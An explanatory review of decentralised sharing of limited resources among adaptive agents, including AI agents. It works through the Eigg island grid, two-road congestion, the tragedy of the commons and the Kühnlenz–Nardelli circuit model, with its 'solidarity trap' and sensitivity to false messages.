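# Sharing a limited resource among adaptive agents: local information, broadcast signals and prices

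## The problem of sharing a resource without a central controller

Resources such as local power networks, roads, fishing grounds and banks of computers serve many users at once but have limited capacity. A central controller can decide who uses how much, and when. Without one, the division results from the separate choices of the users, each of whom pursues their own interest and sees only part of the system. Economists, engineers and computer scientists study the combined effect of these choices and how a designer can improve the result without making the choices for the users.

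The users in this literature are adaptive agents, meaning human or machine decision makers that change their behaviour in response to the results they get. Examples include a household that runs its heater less after a large bill and a program that sends its next job to a different server after the first one rejects a job.

### A small power network and two roads

The Isle of Eigg, off the west coast of Scotland, has about a hundred residents and no electricity cable to the mainland. Its community-owned supplier, Eigg Electric, puts the combined capacity of the island's water, wind and solar generators at around 300 kilowatts, though the three sources rarely all peak together. Each house may draw at most 5 kilowatts at a time, enough for a kettle and a washing machine. Sixty houses drawing that much at once would need the generators' full capacity. Within the limit, each household decides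 for itself how much electricity to use and when.

Drivers with two routes to work face a different choice. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) uses a version of this choice as a test case. The two roads are identical, and each becomes slower as more drivers choose it. Every driver makes the trip, so they decide only which road to take.

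These two kinds of problem cause different failures and need different solutions. On the power network, the danger is that total use gets too high, so the supply fails or an expensive backup has to start. All the agents can respond to this "how much" problem with the same restraint, as when every household is asked to use less on a windless evening. On the roads, the total traffic never changes, and the harm comes when one road jams while the other is half empty. Asking every driver to take the left-hand road would only move the jam, so this "which one" problem requires agents in the same position to do different things.

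Some cases fall between the two. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, considers devices that can only try to use a resource or hold back, such as electric cars competing for charging points. Formally this is a "how much" problem with two permitted amounts, one and zero. But if seven cars share two charging points, the best outcome has two cars charging and five waiting, which cannot happen if all seven make the same choice. Economists call this the El Farol bar problem, after a bar that is enjoyable only when it is not too full. When a resource comes in units too large for everyone to have one, restraint is not enough, and the agents have to make different choices from one another.

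### Private gain and the shared optimum

The standard for good use of a resource here is the shared optimum, the pattern of use that gives the agents the largest total benefit. A few agents may receive most of that total, so fairness needs a separate measure.

The usual way to predict what agents will settle on is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. Suppose fifty drivers are split evenly between the two identical roads. A driver who switches becomes one of twenty-six on the other road and arrives later, so the even split is a Nash equilibrium. Ezaki and colleagues point out that it also gives the lowest average travel time, which makes it the shared optimum too.

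In "how much" problems, where each agent decides how much of a resource to use, the best choice for the individual is usually not the best for the group. The classic example is cattle on a shared pasture. Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons* recounts that the political economist William Forster Lloyd asked in 1832 why the animals on common land were "so puny and stunted". He answered that the owner of an extra animal keeps the whole gain from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage to the grass. The biologist Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, named the argument and expressed it as a sum. One more animal is worth nearly +1 to its owner, but the owner's share of the overgrazing it causes is only a fraction of −1, because the loss falls on everyone. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals.

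Suppose that ten herdsmen share a pasture, and that each extra animal brings its owner a gain of 1 but does damage worth 2, spread equally over the ten. A herdsman who adds an animal gains 1 and loses 0.2, for a net gain of 0.8. If all ten add one, each gains 1 and loses 2, so everyone is worse off than if nobody had. Yet no herdsman can do better by removing an animal alone, since he would give up 1 to save 0.2. The overgrazed pasture is therefore a Nash equilibrium, though not the shared optimum. With a hundred herdsmen, the owner's share of the damage from his extra animal falls to 0.02, and it approaches zero as the group grows.

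Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all", and that the way out is coercion that the people affected have agreed to. His examples are taxes and parking meters. Meters leave people free to park but make it steadily more expensive to stay. Eigg is a better example of agreed coercion than of ruin. According to Eigg Electric, its residents unanimously supported the limit on household power from the outset. People who can meet and make rules are not bound by the herdsman's calculation. The problem is harder for agents that cannot meet or cannot hold one another to a rule.

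The central model in this subject, from Kühnlenz and Nardelli's *Dynamics of Complex Systems Built as Coupled Physical, Communication and Decision Layers* (2015), replaces the pasture with an electric circuit in which several agents share one power source. Each agent controls some resistors, which stand for its appliances, and at every step it can add one, remove one or do nothing. Adding a resistor normally gets the agent more power, but past a certain number of resistors in the circuit, each further one reduces the total power that reaches the agents. They are in the same position as the herdsman, except that the circuit recovers almost at once when they cut back, whereas a stripped pasture may take years. Overuse loses power in the current step but does not damage the next, so the agents can try again after a failure. Kühnlenz and Nardelli present the circuit as a toy model and do not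 claim that it describes any particular grid.

The identical roads pose no such conflict, since no driver has a reason to leave the even split, but reaching that split is difficult. Suppose that thirty drivers took the left road yesterday and twenty took the right. Each of the thirty can see that the right road was faster, and each would gain by switching if nobody else did. But if all thirty switch, the right road carries all fifty drivers, even though nobody was greedy or misread the facts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, covers conflict and miscoordination under separate headings. The pasture is a clear example of conflict, and the two roads are a clear example of miscoordination. Real networks often have both problems. When one road is short but narrow and the other is long but wide, drivers can settle into a Nash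 equilibrium that overloads the short one.

### What a central controller would need

Neither problem is hard for a central controller that knows everything and can give orders. Kühnlenz and Nardelli call the circuit "a fairly easy problem" in that case. With ten agents and a best total of twenty resistors, the controller gives two to each. For the roads, it would send half the drivers each way.

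The economist Hayek (1945) made the same concession about whole economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Given all the relevant information, a settled set of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, he wrote, "the answer is simple enough". But he disputed the assumption that these things are given. He framed the dispute over economic planning as a question of whether one authority should plan for the whole system or many individuals should each plan a part.

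Engineering examples show how much central allocation treats as "given". In the power-grid problems that *Towards Online Optimization for Power Grids* (2021) describes, each unit sends its costs and technical limits to a coordinator, which solves one large optimisation problem and sends each unit its decision. This depends on three conditions, any of which can fail: the units must disclose their data, the coordinator must be able to collect and process the data in time, and the units must obey the decisions.

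Disclosing information can compromise privacy. A detailed record of a household's electricity use shows when people are at home and roughly what they are doing. *Privacy of distributed optimality schemes in power networks* (2022) aims to allocate power well while keeping such profiles private. Privacy is also a concern beyond electricity. In *Scalable Multi-agent Coordination and Resource Sharing*, a thesis on matching agents to resources, Danassis (2022) notes that people must reveal their preferences to get a good match, and counts privacy, communication and computational complexity as the three main obstacles in systems of up to a million agents.

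Collecting the data takes money and time, and more of both with every new battery, car charger or heat pump. It also creates a weak point. *Distributed AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) lists the load on communication networks and the risk of a single cyber failure among its reasons for distributing the calculation. Johnson adds that small devices such as drones and medical monitors have modest processors and finite batteries, and that their links to a distant coordinator may be slow, break down or come under attack.

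Getting units to obey a central controller is hardest when they belong to different owners. A household that must state how much power it needs has a reason to exaggerate. A company may refuse to let a competitor's coordinator schedule its machines. Some systems do not even have a fixed set of units to command. Jacyno, Bullock and colleagues (2007), in *Understanding decentralised control of resource allocation in a minimal multi-agent system*, studied computing on demand, where independent software agents negotiate over capacity in an open system that providers and customers may join at any time.

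A system without a coordinator can still depend on its agents' obedience. Engineers distinguish decentralised control, in which each unit acts only on local information, from distributed control, in which units also exchange messages and work out a solution together. *Control and Energy Management System in Microgrids* (2017) compares the two for micro-grids, small power networks that can run on their own, and notes that decentralised control performs worse because the agents have no communication links. Distributed control can do better, but in its standard form an engineer writes the procedure that every unit follows, and self-interested agents will follow it only as long as it suits them.

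Much of the later work on the circuit takes a middle position. In Kühnlenz, Nardelli and Alves (2016), *Demand Control Management in Micro-grids*, an aggregator measures the total use of a micro-grid and sends the same information to every household, but commands none of them. The aggregator needs to know only this total, while a full controller would need details about every household.

### What the agents can see

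Without a central controller, an agent has only local information: its own consumption and the recent actions of its neighbours. In the circuit, this information includes how much power the agent received and whether each neighbour last added a resistor, removed one or did nothing. It does not include the total or the number of agents.

A broadcast signal is a message about the whole system that every agent receives in the same form. Eigg has one in addition to the monitors that show each home its own use. *Isle of Eigg Heritage Trust / Islanders doing it for themselves*, Ashden's profile from the island's 2010 energy award, describes how word spreads of a "red light day", when demand exceeds the renewable supply and the diesel generators are running. Residents then cut back or put off the washing. This is close to the simplest broadcast signal, an overuse warning with two values that indicate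 whether total use is above the shared optimum. Some broadcasts need no sender. In European grids, the alternating current has a nominal frequency of 50 hertz, and the frequency drops when demand exceeds supply. *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (Nardelli and Kühnlenz, 2017) explains that every appliance on the same grid can sense this drop at the same moment.

Here, a price is a charge per unit of use that changes with total demand and is the same for all agents. Like a warning, it carries information about the system, but it also changes what the agent stands to gain. A selfish agent loses nothing by ignoring a warning, but if it ignores a price increase, it pays more. Eigg's tariff in 2010, a flat 20 pence per kilowatt-hour, was not a price in this sense, because it was the same on red and green days. Ashden reports that the islanders gave every household the same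 5-kilowatt limit, whatever its income, partly for reasons of fairness.

Warnings and prices reach all agents in the same form, which suits problems where agents must hold back better than problems where they must spread out. To spread out, agents may need a private cue, an input that differs from agent to agent. This can be as simple as a random number, as when a refrigerator waits a random time before reacting to a drop in frequency. Nardelli and Kühnlenz also mention the numbered tickets in a clinic's waiting room. All the patients see the same screen, but each holds a different number, so only one stands up.

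### Three questions, and why they matter for software

The first question about any such system is how well agents do with local information alone. If agents that watch only their own results and a few neighbours come close to the shared optimum, a designer can leave them alone and avoid the cost and intrusion of measuring the total. The next question is how a global signal, whether a warning or a price, changes the result. More information does not always help. The thirty drivers above all ended up in the same jam because they followed accurate information.

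The third question is how the number of agents affects the problem. The herdsman's calculation depends on this number. It also affects how much an agent's action changes the results that agent observes, and therefore what it can learn from them. Engineers call the number of agents the system size and write it as N. Where a resource can serve a fixed number C of agents at once, they also look at the capacity-to-population ratio, C/N. For seven cars and two charging points, this ratio is 2/7, or about 0.29. People keep connecting new devices to a network after its designers have finished, so a solution that works for ten agents but fails for a thousand is of limited use.

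People have long faced this problem with pastures and roads, but software increasingly makes the choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) considers AI agents that submit computing jobs to shared servers, each on behalf of its own user. Telling every agent which server is free does not settle how to divide the jobs between the servers, and may send more jobs to the free server than it can handle. Johnson's examples include cars at an intersection, and hospital monitors, pumps and ventilators that share one wireless channel, where overload can delay an alarm. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly decide whether to draw a unit of energy from a common supply, without communicating and with no authority over them.

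Software agents also tend to be more alike than people are. Drivers differ in habit, patience and attention, so they spread out over the roads without anyone planning it. Thousands of agents built on the same model may interpret a message the same way and act on it together. The same risk arises with much simpler machines. Nardelli and Kühnlenz trace it to engineers' habit of designing an appliance to respond sensibly to a signal while treating everything else on the grid as given. Other appliances that share the design will respond to that signal too.

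## Calculating the shared optimum and what each agent wants

A few lines of algebra give the shared optimum for both the circuit and the two roads. The same formulas also give the amount one agent gains or loses by departing from it.

### The best total in the circuit

The resistors in Kühnlenz and Nardelli's circuit are connected in parallel, so each new one lets more current flow. All of that current also passes through the source's internal resistance, which turns part of the power into heat and lowers the voltage across the resistors. The total delivered power peaks where the loss of voltage begins to outweigh the extra current.

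Agent i receives the power

P_i = P_typ · a_i · μ / (a_avg + μ)²

where a_i is the number of resistors that the agent has connected and a_avg is the average number per agent. P_typ is a constant of the source, its voltage squared divided by its internal resistance. The constant μ compares the resistance of the loads with that of the source, and equals 100 in the simulations. The agent's own resistors raise its power in proportion, while everyone's resistors together lower the power that each resistor receives.

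Suppose that every agent has the same number of resistors, a. Each then receives P_typ · aμ/(a + μ)², which is a quarter of P_typ when a equals μ. Utilisation, the power that the agents obtain as a share of the most they could obtain, is therefore

4aμ / (a + μ)² = 1 − ((a − μ) / (a + μ))²

A square is never negative, so utilisation cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when a = μ. At that point the combined resistance of the loads equals the resistance of the source. Half of the power is still lost as heat inside the source, so 100% utilisation means only that the agents get as much power as this circuit can deliver.

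| Resistors per agent (μ = 100) | Utilisation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 100% |
| 200 | 89% |
| 2,000 | 18% |

The peak is broad, so a control scheme need not be precise to do well. Agents that hold half or twice the ideal number of resistors lose only about 11% of the possible power. The table also shows that having too few resistors can be worse than having too many. With one resistor each, the agents get less than a quarter of the power they would get with 2,000 each. In the model's terms, removing a resistor is "cooperating" and adding one is "defecting". Kühnlenz and colleagues caution that a high level of cooperation in this sense is not necessarily a good outcome.

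Anyone who rebuilds the model needs to correct two details. Kühnlenz and Nardelli increase the source voltage and the resistance of each load with the number of agents, N, so that the best number of resistors per agent stays the same however many agents there are. The paper defines μ as the scaled load resistance divided by the source resistance, but its value of 100 comes from the unscaled load resistance, 200 ohms divided by 2 ohms. The printed formula for utilisation also adds up the agents' power without dividing by N, so full use would come out as N instead of 1.

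### What one agent gains by adding

The following calculation of the private incentive uses the published formula and involves no simulation. Let r_i be the number of resistors that belong to everyone except agent i. The average a_avg is then (a_i + r_i)/N, and the agent's power is proportional to

a_i / (a_i + r_i + Nμ)²

The agent controls only a_i. This expression has the same shape as the one for equal users, with r_i + Nμ in the place of μ, so its peak lies at

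a_i = r_i + Nμ

This is the agent's best reply, the number of resistors that gives it the most power if nobody else changes anything. For an agent alone on the circuit, r_i is zero and N is 1, so the best reply is μ, which is also the shared optimum. With two or more agents, each agent's best reply is Nμ more resistors than all the others have together. No two agents can both have more than all the others together, so the circuit has no finite Nash equilibrium, and in any pattern of use at least N − 1 of the agents would gain by adding resistors.

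The escalation occurs even with two agents. Each starts at the optimum of 100 resistors, where its power is scaled to 100. Agent A moves to its best reply, 300 resistors, which raises its power to 133 and cuts B's to 44. B's best reply is now 500 resistors, which raises its power to 80 and leaves A with 48. A then goes to 700 and gets 57, while B falls to 41. Each move increased the power of the agent that made it, but after three moves both agents have far less power than they started with.

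In the simulations, a stopping rule limits this escalation. Kühnlenz and Nardelli's agents change at most one resistor per step instead of calculating best replies, and they are sure to repeat an action only if it raised their power by a set minimum fraction. In a very large system, an agent with *a* resistors that adds one more raises its power by a fraction of about 1/*a*. Most of the runs use a minimum gain of 0.0005, which an agent no longer exceeds by adding resistors once it has 2,000. If all agents had that many, utilisation would be 18%. Other runs use 0.005, which puts the ceiling at 200 resistors and utilisation there at 89%. How much the agents can overuse the circuit therefore depends heavily on the minimum gain, which the modeller chooses.

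Each agent here faces the same calculation as the herdsman in the pasture. In a large system of equal users with a resistors each, an agent that adds one more raises its own power by a fraction 1/a, while the others together lose about 2/(a + μ) of one agent's power. At 50 resistors each, the gain is 2% and the loss 1.3%, so the addition benefits the group. At 100, the gain and loss are both 1%, and this balance is the shared optimum. At 200, the gain is 0.5% and the loss 0.67%. A selfish agent counts only the gain unless a price charges it for the loss.

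### What an agent can learn from its own power

An agent in the circuit judges its last action by the relative change in its power since the step before. Kühnlenz and Nardelli approximate this change, which they call the gain, as

gain ≈ Δa_i / a_i − (2/N) · (Δa_i + Δr_i) / (a_avg + μ)

where Δ stands for the change in a quantity over one step. The first part depends only on what the agent did and how much it already had. The rest is the effect of the change in total use, to which the agent's own action contributes only in proportion to 1/N.

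Take 1,000 agents with 200 resistors each, twice the optimum. Depending on what an agent and the others do next, its power changes as follows:

| | The other 999 do nothing | The other 999 each add one |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 0 | −0.66% |
| The agent adds one | +0.50% | −0.17% |

The agent is about half a percentage point better off by adding, whatever the others do, but everyone loses if everyone adds. Kühnlenz and Nardelli compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, but both do worse if they both refuse than if they both cooperate.

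An agent sees only one cell of this table per step and can draw the wrong conclusion from it. An agent that adds a resistor alone sees a gain of 0.5%, although the system is already badly overloaded. An agent that adds one when everyone else does sees a loss and may blame its own action, even though its loss would have been four times as large if it had done nothing. If all 1,000 agents remove one resistor, each gains 0.17%, but an agent that does this alone loses 0.5% and so has reason to stop.

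Agents in larger systems have a harder time learning about overuse in this way. With five agents at 200 resistors each, when one agent adds a resistor, the effect on the total reduces its gain from 0.5% to 0.37%. With a thousand agents, the reduction is less than a thousandth of a percentage point. An agent with 200 resistors would then see a gain of 0.50% if it alone added a resistor, whether the average agent had 20 resistors or 2,000.

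The level of an agent's power is more informative than the change in it. By the formula for P_i, the power per resistor is the same for every agent and falls below P_typ/(4μ) exactly when the system is overused. An agent that knew the constants of the source could detect overuse from its own meter, without any broadcast. The simulated agents do not know these constants and compare their power only with that of the previous step. Detecting overuse would not change an agent's best reply.

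If all agents always did the same thing, each could use its own results to decide well. The gain from a joint addition is 1/a − 2/(a + μ), which is positive below the optimum and negative above it. Kühnlenz and Nardelli note that the point where an agent stops gaining coincides with the shared optimum only under such identical behaviour. On the roads, however, identical behaviour gives the worst result.

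### The best split on two roads

In Ezaki and colleagues' version of the two-road problem, a road that carries n of the N drivers takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. If a share p of the drivers takes the left road, the mean travel time is

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

The mean trip takes 60 minutes when drivers split evenly between the two roads and 100 when they all take the same one. A small imbalance raises the mean only slightly. If thirty of the fifty drivers take the left road and twenty take the right, their trips last 68 and 52 minutes, and the mean is 61.6. If one driver then switches from left to right, that driver's trip falls from 68 minutes to 53.6. From an even split, the same switch would lengthen it from 60 minutes to 61.6.

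The drivers can come close to this result without any information if each of them flips a fair coin every morning. The split is rarely exact, and the average of (p − ½)² is 1/(4N), which adds 40/N minutes to the mean time. The expected time is therefore 62 minutes for twenty drivers and 60.8 for fifty, while for a thousand drivers flipping coins adds about two seconds. Two drivers do much worse, at 80 minutes, because they end up on the same road half the time.

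This works only if the flips are independent. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* points out that correlated choices enlarge the swings in total demand. In the road formula, if each driver still takes each road half the time, but any two drivers' choices have a correlation of ρ, the extra time is 40(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N minutes. In a large group this approaches 40ρ, because adding drivers averages out their independent errors but not their shared ones. With a thousand drivers, a correlation of just 0.1 adds about four minutes a trip, roughly a hundred times as much as independent coin flips add.

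### Measures to fix before a test

A group of agents can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a tester should choose the measures before seeing the results. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation (2017)*, which simulates learning agents that harvest a shared resource, argues that no single number can track how well a group with partly conflicting interests is doing. It reports the total reward, how equally the agents share it and the average time at which they receive rewards, among other measures. For the circuit and the roads, the essential measures are utilisation, inequality and variation over time.

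Utilisation compares what the agents obtain with what they could obtain. *Cooperate or Collapse (2024)*, a test of language-model agents that share a renewable resource, likewise measures efficiency against the maximum possible and, separately, the share of actions that take more than the resource can sustain. On the roads, where everyone completes the trip, the equivalent is minutes above 60.

Most of these studies measure inequality with the Gini index, which averages the differences between all pairs of agents and divides the result by twice the mean, so that 0 means equal shares. Utilisation doesn't measure inequality, because the circuit's total depends only on the average number of resistors per agent. Ten agents reach 100% utilisation if they have 100 resistors each, but also if one has 991 and the others have one each, which gives a Gini index of 0.89. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness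 Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation (2026)* reports several measures partly because a total can hide inequality in this way, and adds one for how evenly the agents share the work of maintaining a public good.

A low Gini index does not prove success either. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour (2024)* reports that in its common-pool game the index is lowest after a collapse, because nobody gets anything. In the circuit, agents with one resistor each are perfectly equal, but utilisation is 4%. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games (2026)* accordingly reports the index with the average resources per agent and the share of agents that cooperate. The highest possible index also rises with the number of agents. For N agents it is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.999 for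 a thousand, so part of any rise in the index with system size may come from the measure itself.

Averages over time can also hide large swings. A circuit whose agents all alternate between 50 and 200 resistors has the same 89% utilisation as one that stays at 200, even though its load repeatedly quadruples and falls back. A road system that always splits 80 to 20 has the same mean time, 74.4 minutes, as one where the busier road changes every day. Ezaki and colleagues distinguish these cases by recording the imbalance (the average distance of a road's share from one half) and the fraction of drivers who switch roads each day.

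They also split the extra travel time into two parts. Let f be the share of drivers who choose the road that was less crowded the day before. Leaving out days that follow an exact tie, the mean time is

60 + 160[(average of f − ½)² + variance of f]

The squared term measures the travel time added by a steady bias. If the average of f is well above one half, too many drivers choose yesterday's faster road, and if it is well below, too many avoid it. The variance measures the travel time added when the drivers' response changes from day to day. A tester needs both terms, because a crowd that always takes the same road has zero variance but the longest possible travel time.

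The minority game offers two clear reference points for these measures. In this model, an odd number of agents, N, repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the smaller side win. *The Minority Game*, an introductory guide, tracks the variance of the difference in size between the two sides, divided by N. This value is 1 when agents choose by independent coin flips, and a lower value suggests that they are coordinating. *The minority game (2007)*, which treats the model from an economist's point of view, gives a value of 1/N for the best coordinated outcome, in which the sides differ by a single agent.

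The same two reference points apply to any shared resource. One is the best coordinated result, and the other is the independent-choice benchmark, the best expected result when every agent chooses at random with the same probability. For a resource that can serve C of N agents at once, both *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* and Johnson let each agent try with probability C/N, so that average demand equals capacity. With three agents and one unit, two or more agents try 7/27 of the time, an overload rate of 25.9%. With four agents and two units, the overload rate is 31.25%.

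C/N is a convenient probability, but not always the best one. In the example of seven cars and two charging points, assume that an overload leaves every car uncharged. If each car tries with probability 2/7, the points are overloaded 32% of the time and charge an average of 0.90 cars per round. Lowering the probability to about 0.24 cuts overloads to 22% and raises the average to 0.94. An even lower probability would reduce overloads further but leave the points idle more often, so the overload rate is not very informative without a measure of how much the points are used.

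The size of each overload matters as well as the frequency. When a thousand agents share 500 units and each independently requests one with probability C/N, demand exceeds capacity in 49% of rounds, but it typically differs from capacity by only about 16 requests, or 3%. Frequency alone would make this system look worse than the one with four agents.

| Problem | Best coordinated result | Independent-choice benchmark |
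|---|---|---|
| Circuit with μ = 100 | 100% utilisation | 100% utilisation |
| Two roads, 50 drivers | 60 minutes | 60.8 minutes |
| Seven cars, two charging points | 2 cars charged per round | 0.94 cars charged per round |

The gap between the two columns is the most that coordination can add when agents already choose well independently. For the cars, it is more than half of the capacity, which could justify a booking system. For fifty drivers, it is less than a minute. The circuit has no gap, because every agent can hold 100 resistors. The difficulty there is getting selfish agents to keep holding that number.

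## Running the system on local information alone

Kühnlenz and Nardelli built their simulation to see whether agents can find the shared optimum of 100 resistors each using only local information. Five agents do this well, but larger groups do not, and a group of a hundred fails differently from a group of a thousand.

### How each agent decides

The agents start with random numbers of resistors that together fall short of the optimum. From then on, every agent applies the same rule at every step:

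1. If its last action raised its power by at least the minimum gain, it repeats that action.
2. If not, it adds up its neighbours' last actions, counting an addition as +1, a removal as −1 and inaction as 0. If the sum is negative, it removes a resistor.
3. If the sum is zero or more, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and compares it with its selfishness, a number in the same range that it received at the start and never changes. If the draw is higher, it removes a resistor. If not, it draws again, and adds a resistor if the new number is below its selfishness. Otherwise it does nothing.

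An agent with selfishness s that reaches the third step therefore removes a resistor with probability 1 − s, adds one with probability s² and does nothing with probability s(1 − s). Selfishness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so on average these probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Only agents with a selfishness above about 0.62 add more often than they remove. The rule favours restraint whenever an action brings no benefit, even before neighbours have any influence.

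Suppose an agent with a selfishness of 0.7 has 150 resistors, on a ring of 1,000 agents that also average 150. The minimum gain is 0.005, or 0.5%. The agent adds a resistor while total use otherwise stays the same, and its power rises by 0.67%. This exceeds the minimum, so the agent adds another in the next round without consulting the others. This time the other agents also add half a resistor each on average. The extra load lowers the agent's power by 0.4%, leaving a net gain of only 0.26%.

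The agent now looks at what its two neighbours did. If one removed a resistor and the other did nothing, their actions sum to −1 and the agent removes one too. If one removed a resistor and the other added one, the sum is zero and the agent chooses at random, with a 30% chance of removing a resistor, a 49% chance of adding one and a 21% chance of doing nothing.

Removals almost never pass the test in the first step. This agent loses power if it alone removes a resistor, and even if all 1,000 agents removed one together, it would gain only 0.13%, well short of the minimum. Agents at this level keep removing resistors because their neighbours do or because of a random draw, not because they gain from it.

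### What happens at different sizes

The same rule produces different behaviour as the number of agents grows:

| Agents | Actions over time (minimum gain 0.0005) | Power obtained (minimum gain 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No run shown | Very close to the optimum |
| 10 | Adding and removing alternate, like a checkerboard | Fairly close to the optimum |
| 100 | Removal spreads to almost everyone, then suddenly collapses | Stable periods, then large jumps |
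| 1,000 | Removal dominates, with a few streaks of adding | Steady, but never close to the optimum |

Each column describes a typical run, but the two runs used minimum gains that differ by a factor of ten, so the columns do not describe the same system. The exact sizes at which behaviour changes may depend on the minimum gain. In their follow-up study, Kühnlenz and colleagues report that the system stays very close to the optimum only with fewer than ten agents.

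In the waves at a hundred agents, the system comes closest to the optimum when nearly all the agents are removing resistors, because it is overused the rest of the time. Once it recovers, the agents stop holding back and the number of resistors climbs again, so someone who sampled the system only near the optimum would wrongly conclude that it worked.

A system of a thousand agents is more predictable than a smaller one because the load stays steady once most agents have stopped changing anything. Kühnlenz and Nardelli found that in large systems a few agents receive most of the power.

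### The solidarity trap

Kühnlenz and Nardelli call the condition of those inactive agents "cooperative solidarity" or the solidarity trap. An agent whose gains are too small copies its neighbours' removals until it has one resistor left, the minimum the model allows. It can go no lower, but it still counts as removing and tells its neighbours so. Its power then changes only when total use changes, and in a large system total use hardly changes from one step to the next. The agent sees no gain, so it looks at its neighbours, finds that they are all removing, and stays at one resistor, as they do for the same reason.

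A self-interested agent would leave this trap, because a second resistor would almost double its power. But the agent never tries one, because the rule lets it experiment only when its neighbours are not showing restraint. The trap therefore results from copying, and agents that occasionally tried something at random would not stay in it. Kühnlenz and Nardelli acknowledge that they chose the decision rule arbitrarily, to be easy to understand and justify. Their results are good evidence that local information can fail in this way, but only weak evidence that this failure is inevitable.

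The number of agents, N, determines how easily trapped agents detect a recovery. At the optimum, one removal raises every other agent's power by 1/(100N). With a minimum gain of 0.0005, a trapped agent detects a recovery only if removals exceed additions by at least 5% of the population in a single step, which means by one agent when N is 10, five when N is 100 and fifty when N is 1,000.

Suppose that nine agents in ten are trapped, that total use is at the optimum, and that each of the remaining agents adds or removes a resistor with equal probability. In a group of ten, the one active agent produces a noticeable recovery every second step on average. In a group of a hundred, a noticeable recovery requires at least eight of the ten active agents to remove a resistor in the same step, which happens about once in 18 steps. In a group of a thousand, it requires at least 75 of the hundred active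 agents, which happens less than once in three million steps. The calculation is only approximate, because agents in real runs influence one another, but it shows why a group of a hundred can escape by chance and a group of a thousand almost never does.

Kühnlenz and Nardelli explain the waves in the same way. In a mid-sized system, enough agents sometimes cut back together for all the trapped agents to see a gain. The trapped agents then stop seeking cooperation, since they are already at the minimum and the system has recovered. The printed rule does not quite produce this result, because its first step has an agent that sees a sufficient gain repeat its last action, which for a trapped agent is removal. The explanation implies a special case for agents that have nothing left to remove. Kühnlenz and Nardelli published their code, and anyone who rebuilds the model should check how the code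 treats this case.

The trap also makes the share of cooperators a poor guide to how well the system works. Imagine 1,000 agents, of whom 900 are trapped with one resistor each:

| Resistors held by each of the other 100 agents | Average per agent | Utilisation | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4% | 0 |
| 200 | 21 | 57% | 0.86 |
| 2,000 | 201 | 89% | 0.90 |

At least 90% of the agents count as cooperators in every row. In the first two rows the group leaves available power unused, and in the last it overuses the circuit. An operator who saw only this percentage could not tell whether to ask for more restraint or less.

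### The minimum gain, the network and false messages

The modeller's choice of minimum gain shifts the balance between adding and removing. Kühnlenz and Nardelli found more cooperation when the minimum was high than when it was low. With a high minimum, fewer additions count as successes, so more agents reach the later steps of the rule, which favour removal. Waves appeared only in mid-sized systems and only for some values of the minimum. At other settings of the model, every agent may stay at one resistor permanently, or the agents may keep adding resistors without limit.

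The communication network determines whose restraint an agent copies. Kühnlenz and Nardelli compared the ring, where everyone has two neighbours, with two random designs:

- A Watts-Strogatz network starts with each agent linked to its four nearest neighbours. The modeller then redirects each link with a probability of one half, which creates shortcuts across the system.
- A Barabási-Albert network grows one agent at a time. Each newcomer links to two existing agents in one version and four in another, and prefers those that already have many links.

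In small systems the choice of network made little difference, but the results differed more as the number of agents grew. The Barabási-Albert network with four links per newcomer then had much lower utilisation than any other network, even though its agents had more information about their neighbours than agents on the ring.

False messages are the reason. In most runs, each message has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the receiver then sees one of the two other possible actions. Such an error can make a trapped agent believe that a neighbour has stopped cooperating, and Kühnlenz and Nardelli found no other way out of the trap in very large systems. An agent with many neighbours needs several errors at once to escape. Kühnlenz and Nardelli put the minimum at two errors on the ring, four in the densest Barabási-Albert network, and one for agents in a Watts-Strogatz network that have a single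 neighbour.

The printed rule is less strict than this count implies. On the ring, a single error that turns a removal into an addition is enough, because it raises the sum from −2 to zero. With a 1% error rate, a trapped agent there gets a free choice about once in 100 steps. An agent with four neighbours needs two such errors at once, which happens about once in 7,000 steps. By either count, agents in the denser network stay trapped far longer.

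One false message can have a long-lasting effect. If it leads a trapped agent to add a second resistor, the agent's power nearly doubles, so it adds a third, which brings another 50%, and then a fourth. If total use holds steady, the agent keeps adding resistors until it reaches the ceiling set by the minimum gain. This takes about 200 steps when the minimum gain is 0.005 and 2,000 when it is 0.0005. Meanwhile, the agent truthfully reports each addition to its neighbours, which weakens their reasons for restraint. A ring of 1,000 agents carries 2,000 messages per step, so an error rate of 1% produces about 20 false messages per step.

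When Kühnlenz and Nardelli varied the error rate, the number of cooperators peaked sharply at about 1% in mid-sized and large systems. They explain that without errors the system can get stuck with every agent cooperating, while with very frequent errors messages become useless and random draws take over. This accounts for the fall in cooperation at high error rates but not for the rise before it, because if errors only freed agents from the stuck state, cooperation would be highest with no errors. A false report of removal can also push an undecided agent into restraint, which may account for the rise. The comparisons of size, minimum gain and network all use an error rate of 1%, so they describe the model at a setting where cooperation is unusually common.

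Kühnlenz and Nardelli also point out a security risk. If a system depends on widespread restraint, an attacker could break that pattern with a small number of random false messages, without bringing down the communication network.

### Designs in which a partial view helps

Comparing the circuit with other models shows that the effect of a narrow view depends on the task. Agents with a narrow view do worse in the circuit because they need to know a total that no neighbour can tell them. When agents choose between several resources, a partial view can help, because agents that know different things make different choices.

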